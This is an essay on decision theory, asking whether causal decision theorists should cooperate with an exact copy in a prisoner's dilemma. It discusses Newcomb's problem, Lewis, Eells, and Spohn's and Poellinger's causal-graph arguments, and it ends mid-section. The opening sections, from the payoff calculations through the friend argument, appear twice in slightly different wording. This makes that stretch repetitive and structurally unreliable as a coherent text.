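# Arguments that causal decision theorists should cooperate with an exact copy

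## The prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy, and why causal decision theory says to defect

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In one version, the second player is an exact copy of the first, with the same internal state and the same inputs, so both make the same choice. They play once, in separate rooms, and neither can affect what the other does.

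Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about this case. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences, holding fixed whatever the act does not influence. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected outcome conditional on performing it, whether or not the act causes that outcome. Evidentialists cooperate with an exact copy, while causalists usually defect. Several authors have argued that causalists who defect are mistaken by their own standards and should cooperate too.

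### The two calculations

The payoffs are as follows, with the agent's own payoff first in each cell and the copy's second.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

These numbers are utilities, so they already include everything each player cares about, and each player cares only about her own payoff. If the agent valued the copy's payoff as much as hers, she would add the two numbers in each cell. Cooperating would then give 6 if the copy cooperated and 5 if it defected, while defecting would give 5 and 4. Cooperating would be better whatever the copy did, so the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

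Let q be the agent's credence (her degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that the copy cooperates. Under CDT she uses the same q for both of her options, because nothing she does makes the copy more or less likely to cooperate:

- Cooperating is worth 3q + 0(1 − q) = 3q.
- Defecting is worth 5q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 3q.

Defecting beats cooperating by 2 whatever q is. An agent should therefore defect whether it is sure that the copy will cooperate or sure that the copy will defect. Decision theorists call this dominance, which means that one act beats the other in every state of the world that the agent cannot influence.

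An evidentialist objects to the fixed q. Because the copy chooses as the agent does, the probability that the copy cooperates is 1 given that the agent cooperates and 0 given that the agent defects. The outcomes worth 5 and 0 therefore have probability 0. Cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 2, so the evidentialist concludes that the agent should cooperate.

The rule that licenses the causalist's fixed q appears in Stalnaker's *Letter to David Lewis* (1980), a letter of May 1972 that reached print eight years later. Stalnaker's proposal was to weight each outcome S by the probability of the conditional "if I did A, S would come about", and to drop the ordinary conditional probability of S given A. In symbols, with ">" for the conditional:

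U(A) = P(A > S₁) × U(S₁) + … + P(A > Sₙ) × U(Sₙ)

The two probabilities differ when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. Stalnaker wrote that "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" to perform the act, since performing it changes one's evidence but not the facts. With the copy, "if I cooperated, the copy would cooperate" and "if I defected, the copy would cooperate" have the same probability, which is the probability that the copy cooperates, or q in the calculation.

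A causalist need not be surprised by how the game turns out. If she knows that she will defect and that she faces an exact copy, she should set q, her probability that the copy cooperates, to 0 and expect a payoff of 2. Had she cooperated, she would have been right to expect 3. Stalnaker likewise argues, about a parallel case, that acting otherwise would have changed only which bets were fair, so the agent has no reason to wish she had done so.

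One argument for cooperating is that with an exact copy only two outcomes are possible, 3 each or 2 each, and 3 is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the causalist answer to an argument of this form. If the agent cooperates and gets 3, the copy has cooperated too, but not because she did, so she would have got 5 by defecting. Certainty that the two acts match does not make one a cause of the other. Much of the later argument is about the claim that she would have got 5. To evaluate defection, the causalist imagines a situation in which the copies act differently, which the description of the case rules out. The formula cannot settle whether this is a harmless idealisation, of the kind people use whenever they ask what would have happened, or a sign that the causalist has misdescribed the agent's influence.

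### Newcomb's problem and the early history

Most of the arguments for causalist cooperation began with a different puzzle, Newcomb's problem. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A highly reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that she would one-box, and left it empty if it forecast that she would two-box. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the opaque box holds, so a causalist takes both. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* calculates the evidential expected values for an agent who is 95 per cent confident of finding the million if she one-boxes and 5 per cent confident if she two-boxes. One-boxing has an evidential expected value of $950,000, and two-boxing has one of $51,000.

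The same chapter has an argument for two-boxing that also applies directly to the copy case. Suppose a friend can see inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would leave the agent richer. The friend signals "take both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent knows this in advance, so she may as well follow the advice without the friend. If the friend instead sits in the copy's room and watches which button the copy presses, the advice to the agent is always to defect. A cooperator has to explain why she should ignore an honest adviser who knows more than she does. I find this the hardest argument for her to dismiss, and any causalist case for cooperation needs some answer to it.

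## The prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy, and why causal decision theory says to defect

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In one version, the second player is an exact copy of the first, with the same internal state and inputs, and therefore makes the same choice. The two play once, in separate rooms, and neither can affect what the other does.

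Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences, holding fixed whatever the act does not influence. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected outcome, given that one performs it, whether or not the act causes that outcome. Evidentialists cooperate with an exact copy, while causalists usually defect. Several authors have argued that even someone who accepts CDT should cooperate.

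### The two calculations

The payoffs are as follows, with the agent's own payoff first in each cell and the copy's second.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

These numbers are utilities, so they already include everything each player cares about, and each player cares only about her own utility. If the agent valued the copy's payoff as much as her own, she would add the two numbers in each cell. Cooperating would then give her 6 if the copy cooperates and 5 if it defects, while defecting would give her 5 or 4, so there would be no dilemma.

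Let q be the agent's credence (her degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that the copy cooperates. Under CDT she uses the same q for both of her options, because nothing she does makes the copy more or less likely to cooperate:

- Cooperating is worth 3q + 0(1 − q) = 3q.
- Defecting is worth 5q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 3q.

Defecting has an expected payoff 2 higher than cooperating, whatever q is. An agent who is sure that the copy will cooperate should defect, and so should an agent who is sure that the copy will defect. Decision theorists call this dominance, which means that one act has a better outcome than the other in every state of the world that the agent cannot influence.

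An evidentialist objects to using the same q for both choices. The copy chooses as the agent does, so the probability that the copy cooperates is 1 given that the agent cooperates and 0 given that the agent defects. The payoffs of 5 and 0 require the two to choose differently, so they drop out of the calculation. Cooperating is then worth 3 and defecting 2, so on this view the agent should cooperate.

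The rule behind the causalist's fixed q appears in Stalnaker's *Letter to David Lewis* (1980), a letter of May 1972 that reached print eight years later. Stalnaker proposed to weight each outcome S by the probability of the conditional "if I did A, S would come about", in place of the ordinary conditional probability of S given A. In symbols, with ">" for the conditional:

U(A) = P(A > S₁) × U(S₁) + … + P(A > Sₙ) × U(Sₙ)

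The two probabilities differ when an act is evidence of something it doesn't cause. In such a case, Stalnaker wrote, "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" to perform the act, since performing it changes one's evidence but not the facts. In the dilemma with a copy, "if I cooperated, the copy would cooperate" and "if I defected, the copy would cooperate" both have the same probability as "the copy cooperates", which is why the calculation uses a single q.

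A causalist who knows that she will defect and that she faces an exact copy need not be surprised by the result. She should set q, her probability that the copy cooperates, to 0 and expect a payoff of 2. If she had cooperated, she would have been right to expect 3. On Stalnaker's view, she has no reason to regret defecting, because cooperating would have changed only which bets were fair.

Causal decision theorists reject the argument that an agent should cooperate with an exact copy because the only possible outcomes are 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives their answer to an argument of this form. Suppose the agent cooperates and gets 3. The copy also cooperated, but her choice did not cause it to, even though the two choices were certain to match, so she would have gotten 5 by defecting.

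Much of the later argument is about that "would have". The causalist evaluates defection by imagining a situation in which the copies choose differently, which the description of the case rules out. We cannot tell from the formula whether this is a harmless idealisation, of the kind people use whenever they ask what would have happened, or a sign that the causalist has misdescribed what the agent can influence.

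### Newcomb's problem and the early history

Most of the arguments for causalist cooperation began with a different puzzle, Newcomb's problem. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A highly reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that she would one-box, and left it empty if it forecast that she would two-box. Two-boxing yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, so a causalist takes both. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* calculates the evidential expected values for an agent who is 95 per cent confident of finding the million if she one-boxes and 5 per cent confident if she two-boxes. One-boxing has an expected value of $950,000 and two-boxing $51,000.

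The same chapter has an argument for two-boxing that applies directly to the dilemma with a copy. Suppose a friend can see inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would leave the agent richer. The friend will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent knows this in advance, so she may as well take both without the friend's advice. If the friend could instead see what the copy does, the advice would always be to defect. Any causalist case for cooperation has to explain why the agent should ignore an honest adviser who knows more than she does.

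Newcomb's problem is named after William Newcomb, the California physicist who devised it. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it at a cocktail party through the mathematician David Kruskal. Nozick published it in 1969, observing that nearly everyone finds the answer obvious but people split almost evenly over what it is. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, with 39.0 per cent choosing both boxes and 31.2 per cent choosing one.

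Nozick's paper already contained a prisoner's dilemma between twins. In *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, Brams (1975) described the dilemma as a "symmetricized" Newcomb's problem, which assumes that both players' choices can be predicted. In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed Stalnaker's proposal, distinguished causal from evidential decision theory, and noted that each of two psychological twins in a prisoner's dilemma faces a Newcomb problem.

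Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, went further and held that the two are the same problem. In his version, each prisoner can take $1,000 or leave it, and leaving it gives the other prisoner a million. So I get my million if and only if you leave your thousand, and nothing I do affects whether you leave it. In Newcomb's problem, I get my million if and only if someone predicts that I will leave my thousand. Lewis treats these conditions as equivalent by using "predicts" broadly. The prediction can come after the choice, as long as the choice does not influence it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as some process occurs whose result could support one. The best such process is simulation, in which a replica of me is put in a replica of my predicament to see what he does. Lewis allows the replica to be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer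 or beads on an abacus, or another person in the same predicament, such as my fellow prisoner.

The table above has the same structure as Lewis's game, so his arithmetic applies to it. A player who defects takes 2 for herself, and a player who cooperates gives the other player 3. Lewis shows that EDT and CDT recommend different choices when the average of two credences exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the smaller prize divided by the larger. The two credences are the agent's credence that the other player will match her if she cooperates, and her credence that the other player will match her if she defects. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.5005, just above chance. With prizes of 2 and 3 it is 5/6, so an evidentialist must be considerably more confident of a match before she will cooperate. With an exact copy, her confidence is high enough to exceed both thresholds.

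Lewis still thought it rational to defect, however alike the two prisoners are and however certain they are of deciding alike. José Luis Bermúdez later disputed the claim that the two problems are the same, and Céspedes (2013) defended Lewis against him in *There are replicas and replicas*. That dispute matters little when the other player is an exact copy, because the case stipulates the feature the arguments rely on, which is that the other player's choice is correlated with one's own but not caused by it. The version now common online keeps Lewis's dollar amounts. In LessWrong's *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, twins who know that they reason alike get $1,000,000 each if they cooperate and $1,000 each if they defect.

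### Common causes and the smoking gene

If neither copy's act causes the other's, the usual explanation for why they match is a common cause, a factor that influences both acts. Here it is the earlier state that both copies inherited. Causalists think an agent should ignore correlations that come only from a common cause when she chooses, and their favourite example is medical.

Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, but a gene causes both the desire to smoke and the disease, so smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* assigns utility 1 to smoking without cancer, 0 to abstaining without cancer, −9 to smoking with cancer and −10 to abstaining with cancer. The agent's credence that she has or will get cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she does not. The evidential value of smoking is then −9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = −7, and that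 of abstaining is −10 × 0.2 = −2, so evidential decision theory tells her to abstain. But smoking makes her better off by 1 whether or not she has the gene. Causal decision theory uses her credence in cancer, c, which is the same whatever she does, so smoking is worth 1 − 10c and abstaining is worth −10c. The same calculation favours defecting against the copy, by a margin of 2 instead of 1.

Most people seem to have different intuitions about the two cases. They find it foolish to give up a harmless pleasure just to avoid learning that they have a gene, but defecting against an exact copy doesn't strike them as obviously wise. A causalist can argue that the cases have the same structure, so anyone who would keep the pleasure should also defect.

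Some evidentialists deny that the structure is the same. If the gene works by producing a desire to smoke, an agent who notices the desire already has her evidence about the gene, and smoking adds nothing to it. Given the desire, cancer is equally likely whether or not she smokes, so EDT also permits smoking. In the early 1980s, Ellery Eells extended this reasoning to Newcomb's problem, treating the agent's beliefs and desires as the common cause of her choice and the prediction. If she knows her beliefs and desires, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction, and even an evidentialist should take both boxes.

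The extension is harder to carry through for an exact copy, because the shared state fixes the act. An agent who knew that state completely, and could work out what follows from it, would know what she was going to do. She would give the other act probability 0, so probabilities conditional on it would have no standard definition. An agent who knows the state only in part still learns something about the rest of it from her own choice, and so about the copy. The correlation between the copies is therefore harder to remove than the one between smoking and cancer, but causal decision theorists still regard it as only a correlation.

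### What a causalist argument for cooperating has to do

An argument for cooperation counts as causalist if it keeps CDT's rule and changes what the agent feeds into it. The argument must show that cooperating is rational for an agent whose copy already exists. Pointing out that pairs of cooperators get 3 and pairs of defectors 2 is not enough, because the causalist already accepts this and thinks it irrelevant. Nor is it enough to show that an agent should prepare to cooperate before being copied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a causalist can call it rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction, and still call one-boxing irrational afterwards. Similarly, someone about to be copied would do well to turn herself into a cooperator first, since this would cause both of the resulting agents to cooperate.

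A version of CDT that Lewis published in 1981 makes it easier to see how the theory could favor cooperating. The agent divides her credence among dependency hypotheses, each a full account of how the things she cares about do and do not depend causally on her present acts. The standard analysis of the game with the copy allows two of these, that the copy cooperates whatever she does and that it defects whatever she does. Defecting is better by 2 under both. Suppose she also gives credence d to a third hypothesis, that the copy's act depends causally on her choice and matches it. Cooperating is better by 1 under this hypothesis, so the expected advantage of cooperating is d − 2(1 − d), or 3d − 2, which is positive when d is above 2/3.

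CDT allows this sort of uncertainty. Stalnaker's letter describes a man who thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a shared genetic tendency explains the link, and who should weigh both hypotheses when he decides whether to smoke. But with these payoffs, for CDT to recommend cooperating, the agent has to think it twice as likely as not that the copy's act depends on hers.

An author can get a causal decision theorist to cooperate by altering one of three premises. The first is the meaning of "cause". Leslie (1991) imagined an exact double in the other half of the universe who throws a stone whenever he does, and said that he "quasi-causes" the double's throw. Leslie conceded that this is not true causation, only as good as causation for getting things done, so a causalist who relies on it must first show that her theory never required anything stricter. The second premise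 is the agent's belief about who she is, since someone who does not know which of the copies she is may not know which effects are hers. The third is the claim that her choice causes nothing beyond her own act. Wolfgang Spohn rejects this claim, using causal graphs in which the decision is a separate event from the act and can have other effects.

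## Reflexive decision graphs, in which a decision causes more than the act

Wolfgang Spohn developed his own version of CDT in 1976 and was a convinced two-boxer for many years. He accepted the usual causalist explanation of why two-boxers end up poorer than one-boxers, which is that an agent can do nothing about it if someone chooses to reward irrationality. He later thought this answer sounded "self-pitying". In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he argues that a causal decision theorist should take one box and can do so without giving up CDT. The paper does not discuss copies, but Spohn had already used the same approach in 2003 to defend cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

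### Ordinary decision graphs

In a causal graph each node is a variable, and an arrow from X to Y means that Y depends directly on X. A decision graph also marks some nodes as action nodes, whose values the agent sets. Newcomb's problem needs three variables: B for taking one box or both, P for the prediction, and M for the money. Arrows run from B to M and from P to M, and no arrow connects B and P. Spohn labels this graph NP1.

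Two principles govern such graphs. Under the "no probabilities for acts" principle, the model excludes the agent's credences about her own present options. She may well expect to do what she intends, but that expectation comes from the intention and plays no part in forming it. Under the "acts are exogenous" principle, action nodes have no causes inside the graph. Spohn derives this principle from the first. An arrow into an act would require a probability for the act given each value of its cause, and the model contains no such probabilities.

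Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, arrives at the same kind of graph by a different route. He starts with an outside observer, who can treat the agent's acts as events with causes like any others. For the observer, the probability of a whole course of events is a product with one factor per variable, namely the probability of that variable's value given the values of its direct causes. When the observer becomes the agent, she cuts every arrow into the action nodes and drops their factors:

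- Observer: p(v) = the product, over all variables, of p(value | values of direct causes)
- Agent: pₕ(w) = the same product without the factors for the acts

Here v is a complete course of events, h is the agent's course of action, and w is everything else that happens. The agent chooses the h with the highest sum of u(h, w) × pₕ(w) over all w.

So anything the act does not influence has the same probability whichever act she chooses. Spohn regards this as characteristic of CDT. In NP1, taking both boxes is therefore better by $1,000, however accurate the predictor is.

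Adding an arrow from B to P gives the graph Spohn calls NP2. He says nobody would dispute that one-boxing is rational if this were the right graph. But the arrow seems to represent backward causation, which he dismisses as absurd. He therefore has to show that NP2 is an accurate graph of Newcomb's problem and that its arrow does not represent backward causation.

### The toxin puzzle and the missing decision

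He starts with a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983. In Spohn's version, a scientist approaches you one evening and asks you to form the intention to drink a glass of toxin at noon the next day. The toxin will make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. If you have formed the intention by midnight, you get $10,000. A "cerebroscope" checks whether you have, and what you do at noon does not affect the payment. By noon the check is over, so you will have no reason to drink. You can foresee this in the evening, which makes it hard to see how you could form the intention.

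An ordinary decision graph of the puzzle has two disconnected parts. In one, drinking affects how you feel, and in the other, the reading affects whether you get paid. The graph leaves out the intention, although the payment depends on it.

Spohn therefore adds a decision node, which stands for the complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. He complains that most of the literature calls action nodes "decision nodes" and so loses the distinction. A graph with both kinds of node is called a reflexive decision graph because the agent using it thinks about her own deciding as well as her options.

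The answer depends on where the new node is placed. If you decide only at noon, the decision comes after the reading and affects only the drinking, so you should decide not to drink. If you decide before midnight, the decision causes both the reading and the drinking. Suppose you would pay $500 to avoid the illness. Deciding to drink is then worth $9,500, and deciding not to is worth nothing. Spohn concludes that you should decide to drink, and then do it at noon without further thought.

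He uses "decide" in a strong sense that includes intending to stick to the decision and refusing to reconsider it, and that rules out even the thought that one might reconsider. In his formal definition, every action node has exactly one direct cause, which is a decision node. He grants that people sometimes decide twice about the same thing, as when a fiancée sincerely promises to marry and two weeks later just as sincerely refuses. But a reflexive graph represents the agent's own point of view, and an agent who expects to decide again has not yet decided.

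The definition allows one decision to cause several acts, and to come long before them, as when someone decides in winter where to spend the summer holiday. It also allows a decision to have effects that are not acts. Spohn says that his whole argument depends on this last possibility, and he defends it by observing that people read each other's intentions from faces and gestures as well as from what they do.

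A sceptic can accept all this and still ask why the agent should get no decision at noon, when drinking costs her $500 and gains her nothing. Spohn's graph avoids the conflict by leaving out any point at which she could weigh that cost. To say when an agent should bind her later self, Spohn would need a general rule for problems with several decision nodes, and in 2012 he thought nobody knew one. He held that this did not matter for the toxin puzzle, because its graph has only one decision and one act, but the sceptic questions whether the graph should have only one decision. *Reflective choice* (Spohn 2025) proposes a rule for changing decision situations.

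### Four graphs of Newcomb's problem

Adding decision nodes to Newcomb's problem gives two more graphs. In the table, B* is the decision to take one box or both, and X is an unspecified earlier factor. All four graphs contain the arrows B → M and P → M.

| Graph | Further arrows | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| NP1 | none | Take both boxes |
| NP2 | B → P | Take one box |
| NP1* | X → P, X → B*, B* → B | Take both boxes |
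| NP2* | B* → P, B* → B | Take one box |

Spohn uses NP1* to represent Eells's argument for taking both boxes. The prediction and the act are correlated, but neither causes the other. By Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle, such a correlation must come from a common cause, here X. The decision is a complete cause of the act, so X can influence the act only through the decision.

Eells claims that an agent's self-knowledge removes the correlation between her act and the prediction. In symbols, p(P | B, B*) = p(P | B*), which means that given her decision (B*), her act (B) is no further evidence about the prediction (P). Philosophers say that B* screens off the act from the prediction.

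Spohn's alternative, which he calls "shamefully simple", is to drop X and let the decision itself be the common cause. In NP2*, the agent's decision influences the prediction and also leads to her act. Suppose the predictor identifies her decision correctly with probability r, whichever way she decides. Then:

- Deciding to take one box is worth 1,000,000r.
- Deciding to take both is worth 1,000,000(1 − r) + 1,000.

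One-boxing is better when r is above 0.5005. When r is 0.95, the expected values are $950,000 for one-boxing and $51,000 for two-boxing, the same as in the evidential calculation for Newcomb's problem. But here 0.95 measures how strongly the decision influences the prediction, so a causal decision theorist can use it.

NP1* and NP2* give different answers because the decision has different effects in them. If the agent could set B* either way, the probability of the million would change in NP2* but not in NP1*. In both graphs, an agent who already knows her decision gets no further evidence about the prediction from her act, so this screening off cannot explain the different answers. Spohn's argument therefore works only if the agent is choosing a decision. If she were choosing an act while holding her decision fixed, she should take both boxes in either graph.

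### Deleting the decision node

Spohn also wants to recover the ordinary graph NP2 from NP2*, to show that its odd arrow is harmless. He does this with a procedure he calls truncated reduction, which removes a decision node as follows:

1. Delete the decision node and every arrow into or out of it.
2. Draw an arrow from each of its causes to each of its effects.
3. Draw an arrow from each act it caused to each of its other effects, even those that happened earlier than the act.
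4. Cut every arrow that leads into those acts.

In NP2*, the decision has no causes in the graph and two effects, the act B and P. Only the third step of the procedure adds an arrow, from B to P, and the result is NP2. In NP1*, the decision has a cause, X, and no effect except the act. The procedure draws an arrow from X to B and then cuts it. This leaves B and P unconnected, so two-boxing follows, as Eells said it should.

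When variables have been deleted from a graph, an arrow may represent only a correlation whose source is missing. For example, low air pressure makes a barometer fall and later brings a storm. A graph that leaves out air pressure usually connects the two with an arrow from the earlier event to the later one, even though the barometer doesn't cause the storm. Spohn interprets the arrow from B to P in the same way and calls it a "shadow arrow". Under his procedure, an arrow from an act to something earlier can arise only from a deleted common cause, so it never represents backward causation.

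The third step departs from the usual method, which would draw the arrow forward in time, from the prediction to the act. The fourth step would then cut that arrow and leave NP1, where two-boxing is the answer. Spohn defends the reversal by comparing effects of the decision that come before the act with effects that come after it. If the decision had a side effect later than the act, the usual method would draw an arrow from the act to the side effect and keep it. He argues that timing makes no difference to the causal structure, so the arrow to an earlier side effect should be kept too.

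Cutting first also treats early and late side effects alike. If the agent cuts the arrow from the decision to the act and only then deletes the decision, no side effect ends up connected to the act, and the result is again NP1. Pearl's method would treat an intervention on the act this way, since intervening overrides whatever normally causes the act. Timing therefore gives no reason to prefer Spohn's order. His reason has to be that the link between decision and prediction matters to the choice and that the smaller graph should preserve it, which he can learn only from NP2*. The reduction shows that the backward arrow is harmless, but it gives no independent support for one-boxing.

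Poellinger (2012) discusses Spohn's argument at length in the dissertation *Concrete Causation* and explains why Spohn would refuse to first cut the arrow from decision to act. The cut would represent an agent who acts regardless of her own deliberation, and such an agent would be irrational. This defence is fair, but a causalist can reply that the cut is only a way to work out what the act itself would cause, and that nobody proposes acting regardless of deliberation.

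### Whether the argument stays within causal decision theory

Spohn denies that he is an evidentialist, though he knows he looks like one because he lets a correlation between act and prediction guide the choice. His reflexive graphs contain only ordinary causal arrows, and he gives weight to a correlation only when the agent's own decision is the common cause behind it. He also points out that two-boxing cannot define a causalist, because Eells was an evidentialist and took both boxes.

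In the standard smoking example, a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, and Spohn agrees with other causalists that the agent may as well smoke. He then imagines a perverse variant in which the desire itself causes cancer, by some route that does not involve smoking. He says a rational agent in this case should not have the desire, and so should not smoke.

The utilities and probabilities from the gene example give −7 for having the desire and smoking, and −2 for not having it and not smoking, as in the evidentialist's calculation. Here the desire itself changes the risk, so a causalist should care about it.

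The example supports Spohn only if the agent can choose whether to have the desire, and people seldom can. A woman who finds that she wants to smoke has already run the risk, and smoking will make her better off by 1 whether or not she gets cancer. Spohn answers that a rational person would not have had the desire, but this does not help her decide what to do now. Decisions are a better candidate than desires, because reaching a decision is something an agent does. But the same difficulty returns if the agent had already decided before she started thinking about the problem.

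### When the agent decides

The scientist in the toxin puzzle explicitly asks for a decision before midnight. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, however, the agent decides when she is already in front of the boxes. Her decision comes after the prediction and so cannot cause it. The correct graph would then have no arrow from B* to P, and she should take both boxes.

Spohn raises this objection himself and answers that the story is misleading. The agent may begin to deliberate only when she sees the boxes, but she need not decide only then. Perhaps being rational committed her to one-boxing all along, and she discovers this by deliberating. The predictor could have detected the commitment by observing how consistently rational she was. Spohn compares it to beliefs people hold without ever having considered them, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. He admits that being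 "committed all along" without having reflected sounds strange, and that this may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem. He insists that it is the only weak part, and that the toxin puzzle does not share it.

Spohn's career makes the comparison with tacit beliefs look doubtful. Almost everyone would give the same answer about polar bears, and would have given it at any time in their adult life, but thoughtful people disagree about Newcomb's problem, and some change their minds. A predictor who examined Spohn in 1980 would presumably have expected him to take both boxes, and so would have left the opaque one empty. If he was committed to one-boxing then, nobody could have detected it from what he said and wrote.

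Spohn faces a further problem because he stipulates in his formal theory that a reflexive model describes the agent at her first decision node, when she knows her decision situation with certainty. If the commitment came before the prediction, NP2* describes her at that earlier time and explains why she should have been a one-boxer then. An agent who did commit to one-boxing can carry out her plan. But one who reaches the boxes undecided, or who discovers a commitment to two-boxing, cannot improve the prediction by deciding to one-box now and would only lose $1,000. Causalists already agree that it pays to acquire a disposition to one-box before the predictor arrives. Spohn goes beyond this only if the agent had already decided at that time, and was not merely disposed to decide in a certain way later.

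Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, rejects the early decision in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). In his definition of a Newcomb problem, participants may have thought about the question beforehand, but they have ample time to reconsider after the predictor fills the boxes, and they may reach a different conclusion. Neal objects that Spohn's view seems to contradict the common-sense idea that people can change their minds in this way. He makes the same objection to Viger and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that the final choice comes from a process that began before the prediction.

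Neal accepts that thinking done before the prediction might influence it. This is why he insists on time for thought after the prediction, without which EDT and CDT would not give conflicting advice. He and Spohn therefore agree on what an early decision could cause, but disagree about whether Newcomb's problem involves an early decision.

People who are free to reconsider can still be predictable, and Neal says that "free" in his conditions need not imply indeterminism. A good predictor could forecast how someone's reconsideration will turn out, but it would then be detecting whatever shapes her later thinking, which corresponds to Eells's X. The predictor's success is evidence of some common cause, but not that the common cause is a decision. The usual story gives too little detail about how the predictor works to determine whether it is.

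An agent might divide her credence between the two graphs. With a predictor who is right 95 per cent of the time, deciding to one-box gains her $899,000 if NP2* is correct and costs her $1,000 if NP1* is. If e is her credence in NP2*, the expected gain is 899,000e − 1,000(1 − e), or 900,000e − 1,000, which is positive when e is above 1/900. So a causalist should take one box even if she gives only a small credence, above 1/900, to Spohn's graph as a description of the decision she is now making. If she is certain that she is deciding after the prediction, e is 0 and she should take both boxes.

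This threshold is small because of the size of the prizes. In the dilemma with a copy, she should cooperate only if her credence that the copy's act depends on her decision exceeds 2/3. A speculative causal story can therefore be enough to justify one-boxing but not nearly enough to justify cooperating.

### Poellinger's criticism and his alternative

Poellinger also wants to derive one-boxing with causal graphs, but he objects that Spohn adds to Newcomb's story the idea that the agent is already disposed, perhaps physically determined, to choose as she does. Making a decision then means discovering one's inclinations. Poellinger thinks this is far from the ordinary picture of choice, in which an agent imagines doing different things and compares the results.

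He then asks what the backward arrow in NP2 stands for. If it stands for a common cause, and that cause is again the agent's decision situation, he sees the start of an infinite regress, because her decision situation includes NP2 itself. Spohn has a reasonable answer. He distinguishes the full reflexive model from the smaller model the agent uses to choose, which leaves out her certainty about which decision situation she is in. The arrow in NP2 stands for the deleted node, so explaining it doesn't require another decision inside NP2.

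On Poellinger's other option for Spohn, which is harder to escape, the common cause is a state from the agent's past that she can no longer alter. She therefore cannot test her options by imagining changes to that state. She can only treat her choice as evidence about it, so Poellinger concludes that Spohn's reasoning is evidential. The early commitment raises the same problem. Whether Spohn's reasoning is causal or evidential depends on whether the agent can still settle the decision that the predictor detects or can only find out what it was.

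Poellinger's own solution, in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* (2013), adds a new kind of link to the graph. He calls it an epistemic contour, an undirected link between things that match without either causing the other. He separates the prediction from the filling of the boxes, and the contour joins the prediction to the act. Arrows run from the agent's decision to her act and from the prediction to the filling of the boxes. When the agent imagines setting her act, she cuts the arrow from her decision but leaves the contour in place. The imagined act therefore fixes the prediction, which fixes the contents of the opaque box, so she should take only that box. Poellinger presents this as a reply to Spohn that is more intuitive and closer to Nozick's original story.

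The proposal avoids Spohn's timing problem. The contour attaches to the final act, so it doesn't matter when the agent decides or how often she changes her mind. But the proposal assumes that the prediction matches the act exactly, and it gives up more of CDT than Spohn's does. A causalist who imagines taking both boxes holds the prediction fixed, because her act has no influence on it. Poellinger lets the prediction vary with the act, while agreeing that the act does not cause it. He concedes that the resulting claims about influence back in time would fail scrutiny as physics, but defends them as an account of how people organise what they know about predictions.

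## Whether one decision can cause both copies' choices

Spohn's case for one-boxing requires a decision that comes before the prediction and influences it. In the dilemma with a copy, the corresponding decision would have to come before the copying. Suppose a machine copies the agent at noon, and at one o'clock the two people play in separate rooms, with no news of each other. Whether they should cooperate under CDT depends on whether the agent decides before or after the copying.

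### Deciding before the copying

Suppose the agent learns in the morning what will happen, decides to cooperate, and gives the matter no further thought. The machine copies her decision along with the rest of her state. If D is the decision and A₁ and A₂ are the two later acts, the graph is:

A₁ ← D → A₂

D is a single event that causes both acts by ordinary causation forward in time. If a causalist who is choosing D decides to cooperate, each person gets 3, and if she decides to defect, each gets 2. She should therefore decide to cooperate. She doesn't need to know which of the two people she will be, since both do better.

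She and the copy have the same internal state and the same inputs, so they will carry out any plan in the same way. This rules out a plan under which she defects and the copy cooperates, which she might prefer because it would bring her 5. An instruction such as "defect if you are the original" does not help, because neither of them can tell whether it applies to her.

Causalists can accept all of this. What they dispute is whether the two people should still cooperate when one o'clock comes.

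### Deciding after the copying

Now suppose the agent hears nothing about the game in the morning. At one o'clock each of the two people learns the rules and thinks about them for the first time. There are now two decisions, D₁ and D₂, and the original's state at noon, X, causes both:

A₁ ← D₁ ← X → D₂ → A₂

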